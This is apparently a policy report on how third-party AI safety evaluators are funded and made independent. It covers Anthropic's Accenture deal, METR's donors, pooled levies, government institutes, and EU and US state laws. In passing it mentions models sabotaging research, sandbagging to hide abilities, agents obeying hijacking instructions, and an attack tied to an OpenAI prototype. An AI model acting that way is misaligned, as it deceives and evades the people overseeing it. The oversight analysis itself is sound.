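A factory's smoke is also much easier to check than a model's tendency to sabotage research. A technician can return with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. AI has no agreed limit for most dangerous behavior, and repeating an evaluation can require weeks of access. Rewarding accuracy is harder still when nobody knows the right answer, although a fund could plant known faults in a test model and see which evaluators found them. Gujarat also had enough auditors for random assignment to make sense, while some AI evaluations have only two or three qualified candidates. The trial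 is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can distort their reports, but it gives little idea of how large the distortion is in AI.

### Comparing the sources of money

The following table describes the usual arrangement for each source. Contracts can change the details, for example by guaranteeing that an evaluator can finish its work.

| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can end the work | What bias remains |
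|---|---|---|---|
| The assessed developer | The developer | The developer | The evaluator wants to keep its customer |
| The evaluator's donors | The evaluator and developer agree to work together | Donors can stop giving, and the developer can withdraw access | The evaluator wants to keep its access and please its donors |
| A voluntary industry fund | The fund's managers | The managers, or developers that stop contributing | The industry as a whole may prefer mild results |
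| A compulsory levy | A body independent of the developers | That body, under published rules | Developers may lobby over the fees and rules |
| A government | Public officials | Officials or lawmakers, and developers where access is voluntary | Officials may have political or economic aims |

Developers have some influence over evaluation under every funding arrangement in the table. Even under a compulsory levy, they can influence the people who write the rules, and they can keep an evaluator out unless the law requires them to provide access. Reuters reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them, which they do whether or not they pay the reviewers.

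### Payment by the developer

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is the largest example of direct payment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's share is a planned investment rather than a fee to Accenture, though AFP reported that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. If Anthropic spreads its share evenly, it will spend about $200 million a year. Accenture will presumably want to earn back its own investment by selling evaluations to developers.

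The two companies also do a lot of other business together. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A separate partnership, which Anthropic called the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, helps large companies adopt Claude. A damning report on Claude's safety could therefore cost Accenture some of its consulting income as well as the evaluation contract. Even if a neutral fund paid for the evaluation, Accenture would still risk losing that consulting income.

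Faculty, the Accenture business that will lead the evaluation, had worked on AI safety with Anthropic and OpenAI before Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026. eWEEK's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) reported that Accenture would gain more than 400 specialists and that Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, would become Accenture's chief technology officer. Faculty's staff know the subject, but the people evaluating Claude do not seem well separated from the company that profits from it. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict, and Accenture referred NPR to those releases when asked about it.

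The arrangement has points in its favor. Accenture takes in around $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic, which DeAngelo would count as protection. But the people at Faculty whose jobs depend on this contract may feel less secure. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Accenture can also work with other developers and that Anthropic can appoint other evaluators. Anthropic was also open about the weakness of direct funding. It wants pooled or government funding in the long term, as it had proposed in June, but none was ready. Paying Accenture directly was a reasonable way to start quickly. Choosing a company that also sells Claude was harder to justify, because Anthropic could have paid one that doesn't.

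Anthropic later published a standard that makes the choice look worse. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic in the ordinary sense, but an interest too small to create dependence can still bias an evaluator.

SecureBio decides case by case whether to charge for its work. For some work with for-profit companies, it asks for enough to cover the assessment's costs, and for other work it accepts no money. It discloses in every public report whether it received funding, never lets payment depend on the results, and gives developers no organizational or financial control over its research. Charging only for costs leaves little profit in a repeat contract, but staff whose salaries count as costs still have a reason to want one.

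SecureBio also earns money by licensing tests to developers. A developer it assesses might also be a licensing customer, so a report that disclosed only the funding for that assessment would give readers an incomplete picture. SecureBio promises in its policy to disclose other potential conflicts relevant to an assessment. It would be most useful for each report to disclose all the income SecureBio received from that developer over the past few years.

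The researchers who signed the September 18 letter wanted embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set conditions on ownership, other business and rewards for particular findings, but these would still let a developer pay the evaluators a flat fee.

Accenture fails the condition on other business. SecureBio meets it only if its licenses don't count as "other significant commercial business", which is debatable. METR seems to meet all three conditions. The Enron case suggests that the letter was right to treat consulting work as worse than a flat fee. But an evaluator paid a flat fee still has a reason to want the next contract. In the worked example, the evaluator gains by keeping quiet even though its fee doesn't depend on the finding.

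### Payment by donors

METR refuses money from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations. It lists as supporters foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, along with individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income by providing technical help to the European AI Office.

METR's funding has grown quickly. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) put METR's share of a $38 million package of grants at about $17 million. METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that by September 2026 METR had announced $71 million of new commitments in six months. Protos doubles this to an annual rate of $142 million, which is misleading because donors may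 spread a commitment over several years and METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

Money is therefore no longer METR's main limit. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. More donations can't quickly increase the number of people who know how to investigate an AI company.

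METR still accepts free use of developers' models. At the rate of the Hugging Face investigation, about $400,000 in six days, a year's use would cost about $24 million, a third of METR's new commitments. METR could now afford to pay for some of its ordinary research use, which would weaken one of the incentives it has disclosed. Paying would make less difference for unreleased models, because developers don't sell access to them.

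Refusing payment and relying on donors made METR less dependent on Anthropic's money, but METR remained just as dependent on the company's information and did not control what it could show the public. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Donor funding may also put some pressure on an evaluator to find danger, because many people who give to AI safety groups believe that advanced AI is very dangerous. METR has agreed with Anthropic that several risks were very low, which suggests that this pressure doesn't decide its conclusions, though nobody can tell whether it affects what METR emphasizes. A few large donors also have more power than many small ones. Koivula and Tlaie, writing before METR's recent growth, call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a larger field of evaluators.

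Donor-funded evaluators can at least disclose how concentrated their support is. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its amount and date. It shows that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch about $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. METR could easily publish amounts too, but its list of supporters omits them, so readers can't tell which supporters it relies on most.

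### Pooled funds and compulsory levies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their 2025 estimate, this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Contributions would grow automatically as companies built more data centers. Anthropic's plan for about $200 million a year is four times the top of that range, so developers can evidently afford contributions of this size.

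One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the first money, with an independent nonprofit running the fund. This would be quick to set up, because the Forum already has a fund for AI safety research. But the Forum is an association of developers, and a company that disliked the fund's evaluators could stop paying. If several did, the fund's managers would learn to choose evaluators the companies could tolerate. The fund would prevent a single developer from rewarding a friendly evaluator, but it wouldn't fully protect evaluators from pressure by the industry as a whole.

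Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust. The trust began with $130 million for six years, and it holds the board members' contracts instead of Meta. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a decision, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to refill the trust. Similarly, an AI evaluator with five years of guaranteed funding would be less independent toward the end of that period, when it needed the funding renewed.

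Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory levy, and their plan splits the powers a developer now holds between two bodies. One would decide which evaluators are qualified. The other, a separately governed fund administrator, would collect the fees, charging larger or more complicated companies more, and would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Neither developers nor evaluators would help run the fund.

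Evaluators would submit plans in response to a request for proposals, and a committee would reject any evaluator that lacked the necessary expertise or security before comparing prices. If several qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages, such as handing over its evidence. The administrator would also keep a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that work. This reserve is the part of the plan most like the repeated measurements in Gujarat.

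The precedents support parts of this design but not all of it. American law requires public companies to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, but the companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to review a bank and require the bank to pay, but it uses this power for particular concerns. Drug companies have paid fees toward the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. They also negotiate review deadlines with the agency when the fees are renewed every five years, so a compulsory payment can still bring influence. Two of the paper's four writers, Uma Kalkar and Rumman Chowdhury, work for Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI and might receive money from such a fund.

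A single fund could also become too powerful. If it bought nearly all evaluations, an evaluator that offended its managers would have almost no other buyers, and mistaken ideas about good testing could spread through the whole field. In the worked example, an evaluator loses nothing by reporting bad news only if the fund's managers welcome it. Letting some evaluators keep their own donors would help, because they could then criticize the fund's choices as well as the developers.

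A levy with these safeguards is still the best proposal for routine checks that every leading developer should undergo, since a developer can't avoid paying or choose a lenient evaluator. But it needs legislation. Until that passes, several developers could agree to pay into a voluntary fund years in advance and give up their say over whom it hires.

### Government money

A government institute doesn't need fees from developers, and it can keep working on a subject that donors have lost interest in. Its own officials decide what to test. But where access is voluntary, a developer can still end the work by refusing to share its next model.

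Political aims can also influence the institute. Officials may hope to attract AI companies to the country, depend on their models for defense, or be readier to criticize foreign models than domestic ones. Kalkar and colleagues warn that government bodies face political shifts, funding limits and salary caps, and suggest that an overseer of evaluators might therefore be better outside government. Salary caps make hiring difficult when developers are recruiting the same experts.

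Governments can also fund outside evaluators instead of doing all the work themselves, as Britain and the European Union already do with METR. This makes hiring easier, and any one funder would find it hard to control a group supported by several governments and donors. But a group funded mainly by one government could find it difficult to criticize that government's use of AI.

### Shares, families and future jobs

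An evaluation organization that takes no money from developers can still employ people with personal reasons to favor one. The clearest such reason is owning shares in the developer. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude from an evaluation anyone who holds direct equity in the evaluated company or has an immediate family member who does. Koivula and Tlaie explain that this can be awkward because many qualified evaluators used to work for AI companies and often can't sell their shares for some time after leaving.

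Recusal handles most such conflicts with little disruption, because a former OpenAI employee could still assess Google. But if that employee still owns OpenAI shares, they might profit from a harsh report that damaged Google. Evaluators should disclose their shares in every leading developer, and an organization should not let someone with a large stake in one developer lead the assessment of a close rival.

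Family ties raise the same concern even when no one owns shares, since a bad report could harm a spouse's career. Recusal works here too, if the organization asks about relatives' jobs as well as investments. It works less well for senior people in a small organization, because colleagues who report to them may know what result they would prefer.

Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to police because an evaluator may not yet know that a developer will make an offer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes economists, philosophers and a former White House adviser moving to AI companies in the first half of 2026. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as many professors. Transformer compares these moves to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they oversee, where the prospect of a job can imperceptibly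 change someone's incentives. Hiring evaluators also brings their methods into the developer, but an evaluator who hopes for an offer has a reason to avoid offending the company.

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, like the one for senior bank examiners. AI evaluators could lose a lot of pay if they had to stay out of the leading companies for a year, and groups that already struggle to hire would struggle more. Evaluation organizations could reduce that loss by paying departing staff during the wait. They could also limit the ban to companies the person had recently assessed, and require staff to report any job talks immediately. The developer could promise in its contract with the evaluator not to recruit the evaluator's staff for a year.

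Rotation can address both personal loyalty and the organization's wish to keep a client. Koivula and Tlaie would make evaluators who work with a single company hand over to another evaluator after a set period, as British rules require for auditors of listed companies. In the worked example, a two-year limit was enough to make honesty the better choice for the evaluator. But that calculation assumes the evaluator won't return. If only two organizations can do a certain kind of test, they will take turns, and each will expect the developer to remember how it behaved last time. Rotation will be more useful once there are more qualified evaluators. For now, having another group repeat the tests probably offers more protection for the effort.

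### The dispute over METR's ties

Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026 named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator. Within days, critics including David Sacks questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The criticism involves two claims, one about money and one about friendships, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

The claim about money spread through a post on X by the writer Kevin Bass, which had nearly five million views when Protos reported on it. Bass argued that an Anthropic stake belonging to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helps fund the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos did not verify the claims, but it cited a Forbes report that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later estimated the stake at up to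 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. A commenter also pointed out that Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving.

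The argument is weakest where it links these donors to METR. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's public list of supporters. The list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so it doesn't rule out an indirect link, but nobody has shown that Anthropic's share price affects METR's income. Epoch AI's large grants from Coefficient Giving are much better documented, and Epoch also tests Anthropic's models.

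METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, AFP reported. Its rules now also exclude any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a leading AI company. METR's founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, once described it as open to donations from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Tightening that rule was sensible. With its reply, METR answered the charge of direct payment but not the one about donors who own shares. It could answer that by publishing how much it gets from each large donor and asking those donors about their stakes in developers.

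The evidence for close friendships is much stronger because it comes from METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges praises METR's candor but argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic under that standard.

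Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's findings, which partly answers the objection about authority, but it still decides which evaluators to admit. METR's difficulty in hiring supports the claim that it has too few staff.

Applying the accountants' standard strictly would exclude many of the people who know how to evaluate advanced AI, since they trained together and often work in the same few places. Their contacts can also help an investigation, because employees may explain a problem more openly to someone they trust. METR's ties to Anthropic haven't stopped it from repeatedly criticizing the company's evidence in public. But friends who disagree about a survey can still share an assumption that neither questions, and a rule about payments would not address that.

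METR could start by moving its embedded staff out of shared offices and recusing anyone with a close friend, partner or housemate on the team they are assessing. Neither step would address opinions that most of the community shares. For those, METR would need someone from outside the community, perhaps an experienced accident investigator or bank supervisor, to read the evidence and challenge the conclusions before publication.

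## Laws, licensing and public evaluators

METR, SecureBio and Apollo can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Governments can change that by requiring developers to undergo evaluations, deciding who is qualified to evaluate, giving evaluators a right to evidence, or protecting what they publish. The rules adopted in 2025 and 2026 mostly do one or two of these things well and leave the rest to the developer. Several of these rules rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria.

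| Rule | Demand for evaluation | Who is qualified | Access to evidence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer applies general criteria | "Adequate", with the details left open | Evaluators control their findings, within their confidentiality terms |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit from 2028 | The developer picks a competent auditor | Everything reasonably necessary | The developer publishes a redacted report |
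| California SB 813 | None | The state designates IVOs | No new right | IVOs report on their methods, not their findings |
| California AB 1405 | None | Auditors must register from 2029 | No new right, but reports must list gaps | The report goes to the audited company |

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it can show that it does in another way.

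Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter creates demand for outside evaluators. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to their own testing, unless one of two exceptions applies.

One exception covers models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full risk assessment. This makes sense for small updates and saves scarce evaluators for the models that need them most. But the developer makes the comparison, and two models that look alike in its tests may differ in ways only an outsider would have looked for.

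The other exception applies when a developer has searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A search made in good faith could fail because there are only a few dozen evaluation organizations in the world. It could also fail because every good evaluator rejected the developer's terms, such as five days of testing and a contract that let the developer block publication. A developer that uses an exception has to justify it to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The office should ask what terms the developer offered.

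Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, good information security, and a willingness to protect confidential information. No public body keeps a list of them. The developer chooses an evaluator and explains the choice to the AI Office.

The code is vaguer about access. Evaluators should get adequate time, computing power and information, and access to a model's internals "as appropriate". A developer could argue that a model's answers and visible reasoning are enough for a test of biological knowledge. Apollo Research would reply that an evaluator who suspects sandbagging also needs the activations. The code has no procedure for evaluators to appeal a refusal, so what counts as "appropriate" will depend on what the AI Office accepts.

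Developers must include available outside reports in what they send the AI Office, and evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. Both provisions are subject to existing confidentiality obligations, so a restrictive contract can still override them.

After a model's release, signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for good-faith testing or publication. A company's procedure for reporting flaws can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms come close to the safe harbor that researchers proposed in 2024, but they protect only evaluators the developer has admitted to the program.

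### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of leading developers. The audit rules apply to companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

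From 2028, each of these companies must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act's main section, which mostly requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company writes the framework itself. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous and how it prevents theft, but sets no limits of its own. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company with a weak framework fully complies, and doesn't have to test any models.

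The audit could still find important problems, because the auditor has to assess the company's internal controls in detail and the framework has to cover the company's own use of its models. This could include a model the company never planned to release, like the OpenAI research prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face.

No state agency approves the auditors. The developer picks and pays its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of these models. Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the Illinois General Assembly didn't define that phrase. Accenture might qualify to audit Anthropic if the phrase refers only to things like shares, but would not if it includes a large consulting business built on the developer's products.

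The law is stronger on access. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. But the company can require the auditor to work on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copying. These are reasonable ways to protect trade secrets, except for the limits on note-taking, because an auditor may need the notes in a dispute.

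The publication rules are the weakest part of the Illinois law. The developer, rather than the auditor, publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. The auditor has no right to dispute a redaction publicly. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. METR negotiated better terms with Anthropic than the law guarantees to the auditors it requires companies to hire.

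The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rules cover, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A published finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine, so control over the redactions is even more important.

OpenAI endorsed Illinois's frontier AI law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm considers federal legislation unlikely in the near term and argues that Illinois, California and New York have therefore effectively set a national standard. The Illinois law lets a company comply by following a federal rule instead, if the state finds that rule's audit requirements at least substantially equivalent.

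### California and Connecticut

California plans to designate qualified independent verification organizations (IVOs) but does not require anyone to hire them. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designation. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from control by the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example after a security lapse or a misleading report.

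The first version of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes along with later ones, was more ambitious. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. That would have created strong demand for certificates, but also for lenient certifiers. In the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a case, which is better for injured people but gives developers much less reason to hire an IVO.

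A later draft would have created a state commission to write the standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond compliance. Lawmakers removed the commission, so the agency will rely on existing standards and on working groups that must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will bring useful knowledge, but they will also advise on who may evaluate their employers.

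AB 1405, signed with SB 813, regulates auditors whether or not they want to become IVOs. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. That could include a review of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish, but probably not a test of a model's hacking ability.

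Registration is not a test of competence. An auditor describes its services and procedures and the basis for any claims about their accuracy, and the state publishes this with a notice that it is not an endorsement. The conduct rules are more demanding:

- Auditors may not assess work that they helped design or operate for the company.
- They may not assign a person who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.
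- They may not punish their own employees for reporting misconduct to the state.
- They must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they received.

The rule about an auditor's own work could affect SecureBio, which has helped developers remove dangerous material from training data. SecureBio would have to check whether a covered audit included a safeguard based on that work.

Lawmakers weakened the rule against auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Earlier drafts barred this for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who expects an offer can therefore start negotiating as soon as the audit ends, which leaves most of the incentive to be lenient. The law also largely exempts licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules. That avoids duplication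 but makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the market than for groups like METR, which may know far more about AI.

Even a simple registry costs money to run. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency charge auditors fees, which could be a heavy burden on small organizations if few auditors register.

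Connecticut is trying the idea on a smaller scale. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pilot under HB 5222, passed in May 2026, that lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's own risk standards. Participation is voluntary, but companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The pilot could show whether a modest legal benefit persuades companies to take part. With at most five IVOs, the state can inspect their work closely, and it should do so before more states make certificates useful in court.

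The laws could complement one another. A developer subject to the Illinois law could hire a California-designated IVO for its audit and cite the designation as evidence of the auditor's competence. But Illinois doesn't require this, so a developer can also choose an auditor that California rejected.

### Federal bills

Congress has passed no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced AI and could block dangerous models, and all three would leave stronger state laws in place.

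The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of three proposals in Congress. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version on July 23, seven weeks after publishing a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The first version would have required very large developers to be assessed every six months by an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed through the Commerce Department. Trahan has since revised the bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

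A narrower bill would assign evaluation to the National Security Agency (NSA). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. Before releasing a model, developers would have to give it to the NSA, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate it and could take 30 more. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews. But the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline, so a shortage of staff at the agency could let models be released without a completed review.

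These bills may not pass soon. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Democrats will control Congress next year and may find some Republican support, but President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the AI industry back.

Meanwhile, the White House is pressing leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, a deadline set by its SI Force, as Hashim and colleagues report. That is a year before California has to publish its criteria for a qualified IVO. The deadline will create demand quickly, but it favors firms with staff available and gives hurried developers a good excuse to choose one they already know.

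The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly objects that the audits and risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would depend on methods that do not exist yet. This is a good reason to begin with requirements that auditors can already check, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, and to add harder ones later. But lawmakers should not wait for better methods, because few people will invest in them if nobody has to use them.

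### Evaluators paid by the state

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2025 it listed funding of £66 million a year, less than half of what Anthropic plans to spend each year on evaluation through its partnership with Accenture. The institute has no legal power to demand access to models, so it needs developers' consent to test them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The government announced these agreements but did not publish their text. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to design a framework for developers to offer the government access to models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. MeriTalk notes that the order rules out using this framework as a compulsory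 license. But Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalize what the administration already does, so developers may find it harder in practice to refuse access than the order suggests.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If a developer's documents are not enough, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Those experts would have a legal right to test a closed model against its developer's wishes, which METR and UK AISI lack.

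The British and American institutes publish only part of what they learn. In late 2024 they published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI also publishes its tools and uses its test results to show general trends and overall progress across models, but not to compare companies. Both institutes withhold working attacks, classified information and developers' secrets. They have good reasons, but the public then depends on the companies for details of flaws in their own safeguards, as it did with the repairs to OpenAI's and Anthropic's products.

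CAISI has been franker about foreign models. In September 2025 it published a detailed report on the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to hijack them. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test the models because anyone can download them, and the finding may well be correct. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to argue against relying on foreign AI. An institute that can criticize foreign companies freely but needs the cooperation of domestic ones will tend to give the public a lopsided picture, even if every result is accurate.

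Politicians can also change what an institute works on. In February 2025, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the Commerce Department renamed the American institute and told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, an awkward job for an organization that also looks for dangerous flaws in that technology.

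Funding is another weakness. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, a small sum for testing the products of some of the world's richest companies. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the act would put CAISI on a firmer legal footing and have the secretary of commerce appoint its director. An official could then no longer abolish it with a memo, but its leadership would depend on a political appointee, and Congress could still cut its budget. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish at least a summary of every evaluation would protect it better.

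### The argument over IVOs

Supporters of IVOs argue that licensing builds a market. Hiring specialists and securing an office against spies is expensive, so an organization will hesitate to do it unless it expects customers. A mandate or a legal benefit creates that demand. Customers also can't easily tell a good evaluator from a bad one, and a license solves that problem. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, because governments may lack the expertise and agility to do all the work themselves.

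The nonprofit Fathom has done much to promote this model. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the California bill's source, meaning the group that proposed it. In Fathom's own survey, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. Public support helps to pass a law, but it is not evidence that the model works. Kalkar and colleagues cite a more cautious study for Virginia's technology commission. Its respondents found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses of AI, and rated combining IVOs with other oversight at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms.

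Critics worry that developers will shop for lenient evaluators, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. Licensing removes incompetent evaluators from the market but doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of those that remain. It could make shopping worse, because an official license makes a lenient report look more respectable. The laws enacted in Illinois and California all leave the choice of evaluator to the developer.

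The Great American AI Act would add to the problem by protecting IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. This would protect even careless IVOs and remove one of the few penalties for missing something obvious. Small evaluators might still need some protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them, so limiting damages for honest mistakes would be a better compromise.

Capture could also happen without payment. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that many evaluators share social circles and ideas about risk with developers' employees. If the state recruits its licensing officials from the same circles, it may treat those ideas as a professional standard and reject evaluators who disagree.

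The remaining criticism is about what IVOs look for. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Most harm from AI will fall far below this threshold. Kalkar and colleagues would rather IVOs assess particular systems in use, because a model that is harmless when drafting emails can be unfair when screening job applicants. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data from its automated system. The agency hampered state audits by failing to give the auditors complete and timely data. An IVO checking such a system would need a right to evidence from both the supplier and the organization using it.

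The gap is real, but it doesn't follow that the first laws have the wrong focus. Employment and consumer laws already cover some harms from systems in use, and courts can hear individual complaints. A lawsuit would come too late, however, to prevent a model from helping to start an epidemic. Lawmakers can reasonably begin with a few very large developers, as Illinois did, as long as they don't assume that the same auditors can check hiring software, which requires people who understand hiring.

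### Separating the jobs

Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing the work among separate bodies to deal with shopping and capture. Lawmakers would decide which systems need an evaluation, and a standards body would decide what evaluators check. A designation body would approve the IVOs, and a fund with its own governors would assign and pay them. The designation body would not carry out evaluations, because it would otherwise be supervising its competitors. The Great American AI Act would not meet this condition, since CAISI would both license IVOs and oversee evaluations of its own.

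Approval would cover only particular kinds of work. An IVO approved to assess AI tutors in schools, for instance, could not automatically assess hacking tools. Officials would inspect a random sample of each IVO's work, along with its most consequential evaluations and any that drew credible complaints. An IVO that reached an unsupported conclusion would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures could lose its approval.

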